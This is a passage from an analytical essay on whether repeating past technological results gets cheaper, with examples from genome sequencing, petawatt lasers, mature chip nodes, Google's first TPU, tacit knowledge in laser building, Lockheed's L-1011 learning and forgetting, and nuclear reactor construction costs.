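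Nearly all modern genomes are also drafts. In 2006, when a draft cost about $14 million, NHGRI estimated that a finished sequence would have cost $20–25 million. Laboratories now make their drafts by comparing short fragments with the reference sequence from the Human Genome Project, so Wetterstrand and LoTempio suggest that the $1,000 genome "is really the $1000 alignment". The project had to assemble its sequence without a reference, so a cheap modern genome repeats only part of its work, though that part is enough for most medical purposes.

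Hospitals must also pay to interpret a sequence. Interpretation adds much less, relative to sequencing, than an old joke in the field about "the $1000 genome and the $100,000 analysis" suggests (quoted in *The complete costs of genome sequencing*). McElwee, Sansom and colleagues (2026), in *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing*, reviewed studies that itemised every step and found totals between £2,114 and £4,423 per genome in 2024 prices. The studies used older machines, and the lowest total came from an Illumina HiSeq X, so a hospital buying equipment in 2026 would probably pay less.

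The saving from cheaper sequencing depends on the cost of the other steps. *Continuing the sequence?* put the cost of testing a child and both parents in Scotland at £6,625, with sequencing accounting for 46 per cent and data analysis for 25 per cent. If sequencing had been free, the test would still have cost about £3,565. Storage adds a smaller amount every year. *Bioinformatics Workflow for Clinical Whole Genome Sequencing at Partners HealthCare Personalized Medicine* estimated that keeping one genome's 300 gigabytes of data cost $40–55 a year in 2016. At that rate, the total storage cost would exceed Ultima's $60 within eighteen months.

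### Where the genomic frontier went

The finished sequence of 2003 still had gaps, mostly in repetitive stretches where fragments look alike and are hard to place. The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published the first gap-free human genome in 2022, adding nearly 200 million bases. Its researchers used machines that read fragments thousands of bases long and combined several kinds of data.

Long reads are becoming routine too. PacBio (2026) lists a long-read genome at $345, and the Radboud group expects to double its output to 10,000 genomes a year without buying new machines. A gap-free genome needs considerably more data, usually from more than one type of sequencer, so the supplies probably cost thousands of dollars, and expert checking adds to the cost. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that anyone will compile a single cost series for work that combines sequencers in this way.

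Researchers have also moved from sequencing single genomes to sequencing very large groups of people, because many common diseases involve small effects from many genes that only show up in big samples. UK Biobank, a long-running British health study, finished sequencing about half a million participants in 2023 for roughly £200 million, or £400 each. NHGRI's programme on common diseases had a budget of $60 million a year from 2016 to 2020, and its centres produced enough sequence for about 180,000 genomes, or very roughly $1,700 each. The official cost per genome was lower for most of the period, partly because it excludes analysis and project management.

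These are large sums, but smaller than the Human Genome Project's. NHGRI's budget for its sequencing centres peaked at $199 million in 2002 and had fallen to $60 million by 2020, while the science became much more ambitious. A new method made the equipment so much cheaper that researchers could do far more with less money, which fits poorly with Rescher's thesis of technological escalation. Some of the expense moved elsewhere, since a study of half a million people also involves recruiting them and following their health for years, and other funders now pay for much of the work.

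### How chirped pulse amplification works

The largest improvement in high-power lasers also came from a new method. The peak power of a laser pulse is its energy divided by its duration. One joule, about enough energy to lift an apple by a metre, gives 10 terawatts (10 trillion watts) if a laser releases it in 100 femtoseconds. A femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second.

A powerful enough laser pulse destroys the laser that makes it. Intense light slightly raises the refractive index of glass, and the beam is brightest in the middle, so the glass acts as a lens and focuses the beam until it burns a track through the glass. Laser glass can safely carry a few billion watts per square centimetre. At 5 billion, a 10-terawatt beam would have to be about half a metre wide, and all the glass in its path would have to be at least as wide. Before the mid-1980s, high peak power therefore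 required very large machines.

Donna Strickland and Gérard Mourou found a way round this at the University of Rochester in 1985. Chirped pulse amplification avoids the damage by keeping the pulse long while it gains energy:

1. A small laser produces a short, weak pulse. Any very short pulse has to contain a range of colours. At 100 femtoseconds and a wavelength of one micrometre, the range is about 15 nanometres.
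2. A stretcher, usually a pair of diffraction gratings, sends the colours along paths of different lengths. If the path for blue light is 30 centimetres longer than the path for red, the red arrives a nanosecond earlier. The pulse is now 10,000 times longer and its peak power is 10,000 times lower. Its colour changes from start to finish, much as the pitch of a bird's chirp does.
3. An amplifier adds energy. A stretched pulse can reach one joule with a peak power of only a billion watts, which a beam a centimetre wide can carry safely.
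4. A second set of gratings delays the red light by as much as the first set delayed the blue. The colours come back together, the pulse returns to nearly its original length, and the peak power rises to about 10 terawatts.

Strickland and Mourou's first version used 1.4 kilometres of optical fibre to stretch the pulses and produced pulses of about a thousandth of a joule and two picoseconds (2,000 femtoseconds). Damage still limits the method because the last grating has to withstand the full compressed pulse, so the most powerful lasers need gratings up to a metre across inside large vacuum chambers.

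### From the first petawatt to a catalogue item

In 1996, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California built the first laser to reach a petawatt, or 1,000 terawatts. It used one of the ten beam lines of Nova, a fusion laser that had cost more than $150 million. At its best it delivered about 660 joules in 440 femtoseconds. A 2-kilowatt kettle takes a third of a second to use that much energy. The laser's glass took so long to cool that it could fire only a few times a day. Livermore shut it down in 1999 along with Nova.

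By the 2010s, a laboratory could order a petawatt laser from a company. The French firm Thales supplied one called BELLA to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, as part of a project that cost just under $30 million. BELLA reached full power in 2012. The University of Michigan used a $16 million federal grant to build a laser that reached 2 petawatts in 2025.

| Laser | Peak power | Energy per pulse | Firing rate |
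|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore Petawatt (1996) | 1.5 petawatts | 660 joules | A few times a day |
| BELLA (2012) | 1 petawatt | 40 joules | Once a second |
| ELI-NP, Romania (2019) | 10 petawatts in each of two beams | About 240 joules | Once a minute |
| National Ignition Facility | 0.5 petawatts | About 2 million joules | At most a few times a day |

BELLA has nearly the peak power of Livermore's laser but about one-sixteenth of the energy. Its designers used titanium-doped sapphire, which can amplify a wider range of colours than glass and so allows shorter pulses, of about 40 femtoseconds. BELLA is better for accelerating electrons, and it can fire more shots in one day than Livermore's laser ever fired. But it can't replace that laser for heating a large piece of material, so the cost of repeating the 1996 result depends on which of these a buyer wants to do.

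Since the first petawatt laser in 1996, some laboratories have pursued higher peak power and others higher energy. ELI-NP, a European research centre near Bucharest, paid Thales about €60 million for its pair of 10-petawatt beams, and the whole facility cost roughly €300 million. Chinese physicists have been building a 100-petawatt laser in Shanghai since 2018. Livermore completed the National Ignition Facility, which was designed for high energy, in 2009 for about $3.5 billion. Its 192 beams heat a pellet of fusion fuel for billionths of a second, so it does not need the shortest pulses, and its peak power is lower than that of the 1996 laser. In December 2022 it became the first machine to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than the laser light had put in.

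### Cheap watts

The price of ordinary industrial lasers has followed a path much closer to that of sequencing. A diode laser turns electric current directly into light in a small semiconductor chip. A fibre laser collects the light of many diodes in a glass fibre and turns it into one narrow beam that can cut steel. In the mid-2000s, industrial fibre lasers cost around $100 per watt of continuous output. By the early 2020s, Chinese manufacturers were selling kilowatt models for less than $10 per watt. These figures are rough because prices vary with beam quality and order size.

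Much of the fall in laser prices came from getting more light out of each chip. Making and packaging a chip costs about the same whether it emits 2 watts or 20, so the price per watt drops almost in proportion as power rises. Car makers and metalworking shops then bought fibre lasers in large numbers, and competition among Chinese suppliers cut manufacturers' profit margins.

The price per watt of a cutting laser is for continuous power, however, while BELLA is built for peak power. It fires 40 joules once a second, so its average output is 40 watts. At $10 per watt, 40 watts of continuous light would cost $400. Nearly all of BELLA's price pays for compressing that energy into a very short pulse, which takes large crystals and gratings that few other customers need. Cheaper diodes could lower the cost of the lasers that supply energy to the crystals, but not the cost of the gratings.

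### Why sequencing spread further

In both fields, the decisive saving came from a new method and could not have come from practice with the old one. The cheap version also differs somewhat from the original. A $60 genome relies on a reference sequence that others produced, and a commercial petawatt laser may deliver a small fraction of the original's energy. Users who need what the cheap version lacks still pay a high price to repeat the original.

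Market size accounts for much of the difference between sequencers and lasers. NHGRI's centres doubled their cumulative output about twenty times between 2001 and 2022. Going from one petawatt laser to 64 takes only six doublings, which under Wright's law, with a learning rate of 20 per cent, would cut the cost to about a quarter. The comparison is loose because it counts bases for sequencing and machines for lasers, but more production experience would not cut a laser's price from $20 million to $2,000.

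Sequencing is also easy to divide among customers. A hospital can buy one genome from a company whose machine produces thousands, but a petawatt pulse, like an accelerator, can't be divided this way. Researchers who cannot afford a petawatt laser usually apply for time on one at a national facility, where a committee chooses among the proposals. That access, like time on Brookhaven's accelerator, is not established capacity, unlike genome sequencing and kilowatt laser cutting, which anyone with a modest budget can order.

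## Do older chip processes stay cheap?

Chipmaking has more established capacity than sequencing or laser science because customers can still order chips from factories that are ten or twenty years old. Many of these factories belong to foundries, which make chips designed by other companies. Foundries sell by the wafer, a silicon disc that is usually 8 or 12 inches across and can hold hundreds of chips.

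Each generation of manufacturing process is called a node and has a name such as "28 nanometres". The number once gave the size of a chip's smallest features. It no longer matches any real measurement, but a smaller number still means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. TSMC of Taiwan, the largest foundry, began volume production at 28 nanometres in 2011 and at 2 nanometres in late 2025. Chipmakers use the newest nodes to make processors for phones and data centres. They use mature nodes (28 nanometres and larger) to make most of the chips that control power, read sensors and run car parts and household appliances.

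### What a paid-off factory saves

The Chinese foundry Nexchip began building a factory for 40- and 28-nanometre chips in January 2026. It will cost 35.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion) and make 55,000 12-inch wafers a month, according to *China's No.3 Foundry Nexchip to Hike Prices 10% from June* (2026) by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. If the factory ran at full output for five years, it would make 3.3 million wafers, and recovering the investment over that time would take about $1,500 per wafer.

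*AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, Georgetown University, 2020) estimates that TSMC charged about $2,900 for a 28-nanometre wafer. A foundry whose factory has already paid for itself could charge perhaps half as much as one with a new factory and still cover its running costs. The saving is probably smaller in practice, because old machines need repairs and few factories run at full output for five years.

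The newest factories cost far more. The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated that a 2-nanometre factory making 50,000 wafers a month would cost $28 billion. According to a headline listed with TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*, a $100 billion expansion in Arizona includes at least four such factories, which would average at most $25 billion each. Press reports in 2025 put the price of a 2-nanometre wafer at about $30,000.

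Design costs have risen even faster. The same consultancy estimated that a complex chip costs about $50 million to design at 28 nanometres and $725 million at 2 nanometres. These estimates assume a large team that designs most of the chip from scratch and writes software for it, so a simple chip can cost much less to design.

| | 28 nanometres | 2 nanometres |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a wafer | About $3,000 (2020) | About $30,000 (2025) |
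| Cost of a new factory | $5 billion for 55,000 wafers a month | $28 billion for 50,000 wafers a month |
| Factory cost per wafer, spread over five years | $1,500 | $9,300 |
| Cost of designing a complex chip | $50 million | $725 million |

The number of chips a buyer needs determines which of these costs matters most. Spread over a million chips, the design cost adds $50 per chip at 28 nanometres and $725 at 2 nanometres. Spread over ten thousand, it adds $5,000 and $72,500 per chip.

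### Did transistors stop getting cheaper?

A newer wafer can cost more and still be better value if it holds enough extra transistors. Khan and Mann compared nodes by estimating what TSMC would charge in 2020 to make a chip with the same large number of transistors at each node.

| Node | Start of volume production | Price of the same chip in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $2,433 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | $1,428 |
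| 40 nm | 2009 | $713 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | $453 |
| 16 nm | 2015 | $331 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $233 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $238 |

From 90 to 28 nanometres, the price per transistor fell by about 21 per cent for each year between the nodes. From 28 to 7 nanometres it fell by about 9 per cent a year, and from 7 to 5 nanometres it did not fall. A transistor at 28 nanometres therefore cost about twice as much as one at 5 nanometres, whereas it would have cost more than eight times as much if the 21 per cent rate had continued.

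These figures make the slowdown look somewhat worse than it was. In 2020 the 28-nanometre factories had largely paid for themselves, while the 5-nanometre ones were new, so part of the difference in cost came from the age of the equipment. At a conference in 2023, the Google engineer Milind Shah showed a chart in which the cost of 100 million logic gates had been flat since 28 nanometres. By contrast, Intel told investors in 2017 that its cost per transistor was still falling at least as fast as before, but it was promoting its own factories, and its next process arrived years late. The fall in cost per transistor probably slowed sharply after 28 nanometres, but it is less certain that it stopped.

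There are good technical reasons for a slowdown at that point. Chipmakers print patterns on a wafer with light, and below 28 nanometres the light they were using could no longer print the finest layers in one exposure. They began exposing those layers two or more times, which takes more machine time per wafer. They also had to replace flat transistors with upright ones, which leak less current but need more manufacturing steps. Later nodes use extreme ultraviolet light, from machines that cost well over $100 million each.

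This slowdown is mostly good news for anyone repeating old results. A buyer who stays at 28 nanometres gives up only a modest saving per transistor and avoids most of the cost of a modern design. The main drawbacks are larger chips and higher electricity use.

### The reversal of 2026

Mature nodes became cheaper for a few years. Chen (2026), in *AI demand lifts UMC, VIS, PSMC revenue*, describes price competition from 2023 to 2025, with aggressive cuts by Chinese foundries. But Taiwanese foundries have been raising their quotes since the start of 2026.

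Part of the reason is that the largest companies are closing old lines. TSMC and Samsung both began reducing their 8-inch capacity in 2025. TrendForce's *Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts* (2026) projected that world 8-inch capacity would fall by 2.4 per cent in 2026, after falling 0.3 per cent in 2025. Zeng's *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (2026) put the 2026 fall at about 3 per cent. TSMC has told customers that it will close a 6-inch and an 8-inch factory by the end of 2027. TrendForce's *UMC Set to Hike Prices in 2H26* (2026) reports that TSMC's chairman said in April that the company would use the space for advanced products. The old lines could presumably have kept running, but the space had become more valuable for other products.

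At the same time, demand rose. AI servers use a lot of electricity, and the chips that convert and regulate it come mostly from 8-inch lines. PC makers also began ordering power chips early in case AI customers took all the capacity. TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts to Extend Mature-Node Price* (2026) found that the ten largest foundries were using 88 per cent of their 8-inch capacity in 2026, up from about 80 per cent in 2025.

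In January some foundries warned customers to expect price increases of 5 to 20 per cent, but it was unclear whether customers would accept them. In April TrendForce's *Mature-Node Prices May Rebound in 2026* (2026) still described broad increases as unlikely, because demand for consumer electronics was uncertain. By the end of June, average foundry prices had risen by 5 to 15 per cent, and foundries were preparing to raise them again.

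TSMC then told customers to expect its first price increase at mature nodes in more than three years, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Advises IC Designers of Mature-Node Price Hikes Effective Jan. 2027* (2026). Chen's *UMC targets 10% ASP growth in 2027* (2026) reports that in October the head of UMC, another large Taiwanese foundry, forecast that its average selling price would rise by about 10 per cent in 2027. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* cites a November forecast that wafer prices would rise by 5 to 20 per cent across the industry, with the largest increases for 8-inch wafers.

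If the increases of early 2026 and the forecast for 2027 both apply to the same wafer, its price will rise by a total of 10 to 38 per cent. A $3,000 wafer would then cost $3,300 to $4,140, at most about a seventh of the reported price at 2 nanometres, so mature nodes remain cheap compared with the frontier. But mature wafers are getting more expensive, so for them λ, the rate at which repeat costs fall in the formula for the lag, has turned negative.

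Besides price, customers face the difficulty of switching foundries. A chip designed for one foundry's process usually needs redesigning for another's, and a new design typically takes nearly a year to reach mass production, according to TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs*. TSMC plans to reduce its 12-inch mature capacity gradually over one to three years, partly to give customers time to move. In its *Foundry Market Bulletin* (2026), TrendForce expects an upgrade at one TSMC factory to affect supplies at 28 and 22 nanometres from 2027.

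The increases also vary by customer. In the second half of 2026, UMC largely protected its big existing customers and charged more to those without contracts. Some Taiwanese chip designers say they may drop cheap products if their own customers refuse to share the higher cost. Anyone who depends on a dropped product would have to find a replacement, even though the technology to make the original still exists.

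Supply may recover as Chinese foundries expand. They account for nearly 70 per cent of the growth in 12-inch mature capacity, and many customers are already moving orders to them. The new capacity will help only buyers who are willing and able to use Chinese factories, and those factories are raising prices too. Nexchip, one of the Chinese foundries, announced a 10 per cent increase from June.

Memory prices have risen much faster. According to TechSpot, by July 2026 memory chip makers had raised their prices fivefold since the previous year because AI data centres were buying so much. Some suppliers expect shortages of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, to last into the 2030s.

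Wright's law predicts that other people's purchases will lower costs, but those savings take time and require new factories. When capacity is fixed or shrinking, those purchases raise the price instead. Existing capacity stays cheap only while someone finds it worth running and richer customers are not competing for it.

### What Google's first AI chip could still do

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is a good test of what a mature node can do. In 2013 Google calculated that it would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months, and in 2015 the chip went into service running neural networks that had already been trained.

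Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, describe a 28-nanometre chip with 65,536 small multipliers. Each can do one multiplication and one addition on 8-bit numbers in every clock cycle, and there are 700 million cycles a second:

65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

The chip's rated power is 75 watts. It can read only 34 gigabytes a second from its 8 gigabytes of external memory, so it has to use each byte about 1,350 times to keep all its multipliers busy. In Google's own services it averaged only 21.4 trillion operations a second, because most of the programs spent much of their time waiting for memory.

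Even so, the TPU ran Google's programs 13 to 15 times as fast as one chip of the Nvidia K80, a graphics processor also made at 28 nanometres. The difference came from the TPU's design, which left out everything that neural networks did not need, whereas the K80 had to handle many kinds of work.

A current accelerator is a much harder comparison. NVIDIA rates its Rubin processor at 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes a second. A 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 of them, so each uses 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling.

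Matching Rubin's arithmetic speed would take 191 TPUs (17,500 ÷ 92). Google put four TPUs in a server rated at 861 watts, so 191 would fill 48 servers and draw 41 kilowatts. Their combined memory bandwidth would be 6.5 terabytes a second (191 × 34 gigabytes a second), about a third of Rubin's. Matching the bandwidth as well would take 565 TPUs and 122 kilowatts.

Jouppi and colleagues also modelled a better TPU that Google could have made at 28 nanometres with more time. Its GDDR5 memory, a type then common in graphics cards, would have raised bandwidth more than fivefold. The power of a four-chip server would have risen only to about 900 watts.

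| | Chips | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 1 | 19.2 terabytes a second | 2.5 kilowatts |
| Original TPU, matching Rubin's arithmetic | 191 | 6.5 terabytes a second | 41 kilowatts |
| Original TPU, matching Rubin's bandwidth | 565 | 19.2 terabytes a second | 122 kilowatts |
| Redesigned TPU | 191 | Over 32 terabytes a second | 43 kilowatts |

So a better design at the same node could close the gap in total memory bandwidth. Google chose slow memory for the original TPU partly on purpose. The Next Platform's *First In-Depth Look at Google’s TPU Architecture* quotes an explanation that Google wanted something cheap and low-power, and that the fastest memory seemed excessive for running trained models.

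The power gap is harder to close. The redesigned TPUs would need about 17 times as much power as Rubin, even though their figure leaves out cooling. More than half of each server's power goes to its ordinary processors, so a better server could use much less. But the 191 TPU chips alone are rated at 14 kilowatts, nearly six times Rubin's total. Much of this remaining gap comes from older transistors, which need more energy each time they switch.

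The comparison also depends on the number format. Rubin's figure is for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a wider range of values than the 8-bit integers the TPU uses. For integers, Wccftech lists Rubin at only 250 trillion operations a second, which three TPUs could match. Nvidia has evidently focused on the floating-point format that modern models use. A 28-nanometre chip designed for that format would probably fit fewer multipliers into the same area.

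Another difficulty is connecting the chips. A language model with 100 billion parameters, each stored as one byte, takes up 100 gigabytes, and the hardware has to read all of it to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Rubin's bandwidth allows up to 192 tokens a second for a single user. The 191 original TPUs could produce 65, and the redesigned ones over 300, but only if each chip held a small part of the model and never had to wait for the others.

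In practice the chips would wait a lot, because they have to combine their results at least once per layer. An 80-layer model producing 65 tokens a second would need over 5,000 exchanges a second. Each TPU communicates through a standard expansion slot that carries about 16 gigabytes a second in each direction, roughly a hundredth of what Rubin's links can carry. Designers could add faster links at 28 nanometres, but these would take up space and use more power, and splitting a model among 191 chips would still involve more communication than running it on one.

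The TPU is at most half the size of a large Intel processor of its time, or about 330 square millimetres. A 12-inch wafer has room for about 177 chips of that size. If a quarter of them are faulty, 191 good chips take about 1.44 wafers, or roughly $4,300 of silicon at $3,000 a wafer. A 38 per cent rise in wafer prices would add about $1,600.

The chips would also need about 1,500 gigabytes of memory. At a hypothetical $3 a gigabyte, that would cost about $4,600, or $23,000 after a fivefold price increase. Electricity would soon cost more than the memory at either price. Running 43 kilowatts all year costs about $38,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with $2,200 for Rubin. Advanced accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so within a few years the extra electricity could cost more than buying the newer chip.

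The old chip makes more sense for the work it was built for. The programs that Jouppi and colleagues tested included parts of Google's search ranking and translation systems and AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. The largest had 100 million parameters, so any of them would fit in a single TPU's memory many times over. Models of that size avoid most of the communication problem, and a 28-nanometre chip can still run them well.

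### How small buyers get chips made

For someone who wants only 191 chips, the fixed costs of design and masks are a bigger problem than the price of wafers. If the design cost $50 million, it would add over $260,000 to the cost of each chip. Even a cheap design needs a set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer, and at 28 nanometres a set can cost more than $1 million.

Shared production runs divide this cost. An organiser combines designs from many customers on one set of masks, and each customer receives a few dozen or a few hundred chips. If the masks and wafers for a run cost $1.5 million and 30 customers share them equally, each pays $50,000. Universities have used such runs since 1981, when the American service MOSIS began, and Europractice offers a similar service in Europe. Customers may wait months for the next run and cannot order large quantities this way.

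Designers also need a process design kit, a set of files that describes what a particular factory can make and how its transistors behave. Foundries normally provide these only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. In 2020 Google and the American foundry SkyWater published a free kit for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, so anyone could design a chip for it without asking permission. GlobalFoundries later published a free one for a 180-nanometre process, and the German research institute IHP did the same for a 130-nanometre process.

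These open processes are much older than the 28-nanometre one Google used for the TPU. As a rough guide, area grows with the square of the node's number, so a circuit at 130 nanometres would take up about 21 times as much space as at 28. A typical shared run on SkyWater's process gave each customer about 10 square millimetres, which would hold a few hundred of the TPU's 65,536 multipliers. That is enough space for teaching, sensors and simple controllers, but far too little for a useful AI accelerator.

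The Californian company Efabless organised many of these runs. Google paid for some of them so that people with open-source designs could take part for free, and other customers could buy about 100 chips for roughly $10,000. Efabless ran out of money and closed in early 2025, leaving some customers unsure whether they would ever receive chips that were already in production. Tiny Tapeout, a project that lets students and hobbyists buy a small part of a shared chip, turned to IHP. Later that year a new company, ChipFoundry, began selling places on SkyWater runs again. SkyWater's factory had stayed open throughout, but for several months small customers were without the company that had combined their orders into one large enough for the factory to accept.

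## When does repeating a past result stay expensive?

When Efabless closed, SkyWater still had its factory and its engineers, so small customers lost only a few months. Repeating an old result is much harder when the people who knew how have left, or when nobody ever built enough of the machines to get good at making them. In some industries, costs have risen even while companies kept building.

### A laser that nobody could copy from papers

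In January 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of carbon dioxide laser. Higher gas pressure gives these lasers more power, but it tends to make the current that excites the gas collapse into an arc. The laboratory used pulses too short for an arc to form, and kept the voltage manageable by sending the current across the laser beam instead of along it. It called this a transversely excited atmospheric-pressure laser, or TEA laser. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and a laser laboratory would already own much of it. Anyone who had built one before could build the simplest version in a few days.

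For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser, or were trying to, by the summer of 1971. Nobody he spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with them. In four of the twelve transfers he traced, people moved between laboratories for long periods. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and failed both times.

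Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. One of the Canadians told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Laboratories worried that larger rivals would take their ideas, so they answered visitors' questions but did not volunteer information.

The builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. A visitor from the Canadian laboratory noticed this only because he had met the problem before. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group tried to follow the equations and failed. But a second British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked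 well.

Collins attributed much of this to tacit knowledge, practical skill that people pass on by working together and that documents do not fully capture. Each of these laboratories could afford the laser on the day it was announced, so the formula would give a lag of zero. Yet some were still trying to get one working eighteen months later.

Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins acknowledged that a new experimental field probably suited his argument unusually well. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, but an American group trying to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances. Experts could also build the laser without copying, as a British and a French laboratory did when they built the more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians. Two Canadian companies were soon selling the laser, so anyone who only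 wanted the beam no longer needed the skill to build one. One British laboratory bought a laser after failing to build its own. Tacit knowledge therefore raises repeat costs most where nobody sells the finished product.

The delay can be much longer than eighteen months. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how long a crystal keeps vibrating once set in motion, about twenty years before anyone in the West managed to repeat the measurement in 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributed at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

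If a skill exists only in people, it can disappear when they retire. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if weapons design stopped and nobody trained a new generation, starting again would partly require reinvention. They relied on the history of how nuclear weapons spread and on designers' recollections. Designers may overestimate how hard they would be to replace, and a later group would still know that such weapons can be built. The argument is plausible, but it is a prediction about a long halt rather than a report of one.

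### An aircraft maker that forgot

Lockheed lost some of its skill while it was still building aircraft. It made 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984 and recorded the direct labour for each. Benkard found in *Learning and Forgetting* that the first 112 followed an ordinary learning curve with a learning rate of 30 per cent. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about one-sixth as many as the first. After that the hours per aircraft rose again, although Lockheed's cumulative output, the usual measure of experience, was still growing. Demand for airliners was erratic, and output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year.

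Benkard replaced cumulative production in Wright's law with a stock of experience that wears away:

Eₜ = δ · Eₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

Here E is the stock of experience in a given month, q is the number of aircraft finished in a month, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. Wright's law assumes δ is 1. Benkard estimated it at 0.96, so only 61 per cent of the experience at the start of a year is left at the end (0.96¹²). The learning rate for the experience Lockheed kept was higher than usual, at 35 to 40 per cent.

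These estimates imply that halting production would be expensive. The table shows how much more labour the next aircraft would need after a halt, based on Benkard's values (δ of 0.96 and b of 0.63).

| Length of halt | Experience left | Labour for the next aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 1.4 times as much |
| 2 years | 38% | 1.9 times as much |
| 5 years | 9% | 4.7 times as much |

The last row is an extrapolation, because Lockheed never stopped production for close to five years. The same model implies that steady production eventually stops bringing further savings. At 20 aircraft a year, the stock of experience levels off at about 42 aircraft's worth, and each new aircraft then only replaces experience the company loses.

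Staff turnover probably explains much of the loss. Lockheed's union contract let senior workers claim better jobs as they opened up, so one vacancy could move as many as ten people, who then had to be retrained. Lockheed also lost experience when it introduced a version with a shorter fuselage. Only about 70 per cent of the experience carried over, so the first aircraft of the new version needed about 25 per cent more labour than one of the older version would have.

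Benkard also tested other explanations, including a strike in 1977 and the difficulty of building two versions at once, and none fitted the figures as well as forgetting did. But he studied only one aircraft programme, and he doubted that forgetting matters in every industry. Researchers had documented it in aircraft, ships and service franchises, which all rely heavily on labour and have high staff turnover. Ford's wartime armoured cars kept getting quicker to build after output fell, though only months had passed.

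When forgetting is this fast, progress elsewhere is unlikely to make up for a halt. Labour needs would rise at a continuous rate of about 31 per cent a year, roughly three times the rate at which solar modules got cheaper.

### Reactors that cost more each time

Nuclear power stations are the best-known example of something that became more expensive as more were built. France had unusually good conditions for learning, because regulation was stable and one state-owned utility ordered reactors in large batches of standard designs. The utility built 58 pressurised-water reactors in six series.

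| Series | Size (megawatts) | Reactors | Average construction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 6 | 63 months |
| CP1 | 900 | 18 | 65 months |
| CP2 | 900 | 10 | 67 months |
| P4 | 1,300 | 8 | 78 months |
| P'4 | 1,300 | 12 | 90 months |
| N4 | 1,500 | 4 | 126 months |

Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, estimated that inflation-adjusted construction costs rose from about 4,200 francs per kilowatt in the mid-1970s to about 14,500 for the last four reactors. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, called this "negative learning by doing". He had no cost data for individual reactors, so he divided each year's total spending among those under construction. Under 24 sets of assumptions, the increase was between threefold and 4.2-fold.

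Much of the increase came from decisions not to repeat earlier designs. Grubler blamed the move to larger reactors, the replacement of tested American designs with French ones, and above all the largely new design of the last four reactors. France had also ordered more capacity than it needed and stretched out construction to keep its specialists employed. He thought better safety features played only a small part. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, notes that costs rose only modestly within the 900-megawatt series. But building 34 reactors of the same size did not make construction faster.

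Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus concluded in a 2016 paper that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. They collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those ever built. According to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the paper, costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell continuously. South Korea began with imported reactors of proven design, and a single utility designed, built and ran its plants.

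Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, whose earlier work the paper had criticised, disagreed in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2016). They pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs had fallen in the modern era, and that its figures came from the utility without an independent audit. They also complained that the data were unavailable. The Breakthrough Institute has since put its dataset online, which lets others check the analysis but does not amount to an audit of the Korean figures.

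Their other main objection was that the paper used overnight costs, which leave out interest during construction, as if the reactor had been built in one night. Suppose a reactor has an overnight cost of $5 billion, spent evenly over the construction period and borrowed at 7 per cent. The total is about $6.0 billion if construction takes five years and about $7.2 billion if it takes ten. French construction times doubled between the first series and the last, so overnight costs understate how much more expensive the later reactors were.

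China's record supports Lovering's side to some extent. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, found that overnight costs in China halved by the early 2000s and then stayed largely stable, while American costs rose about tenfold from the 1960s. China replaced imported components with domestic ones, some of which cost half as much, and usually finished a reactor in five or six years. But replacing imports mostly saves money once. China went on to build dozens more reactors, and if costs had fallen by Wright's 20 per cent with each doubling of the number built, three doublings would have halved them again. Safety features that China added after the 2011 Fukushima accident may have offset some of those savings.

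So I think the evidence suggests that costs don't have to rise, but it gives little reason to expect them to fall steadily. Both sides accept that costs depend heavily on a country's institutions. A country that wants to repeat an old reactor therefore can't count on others' experience to make construction cheaper, as a buyer of solar panels can. It also may not be allowed to build the old design if safety rules have changed.

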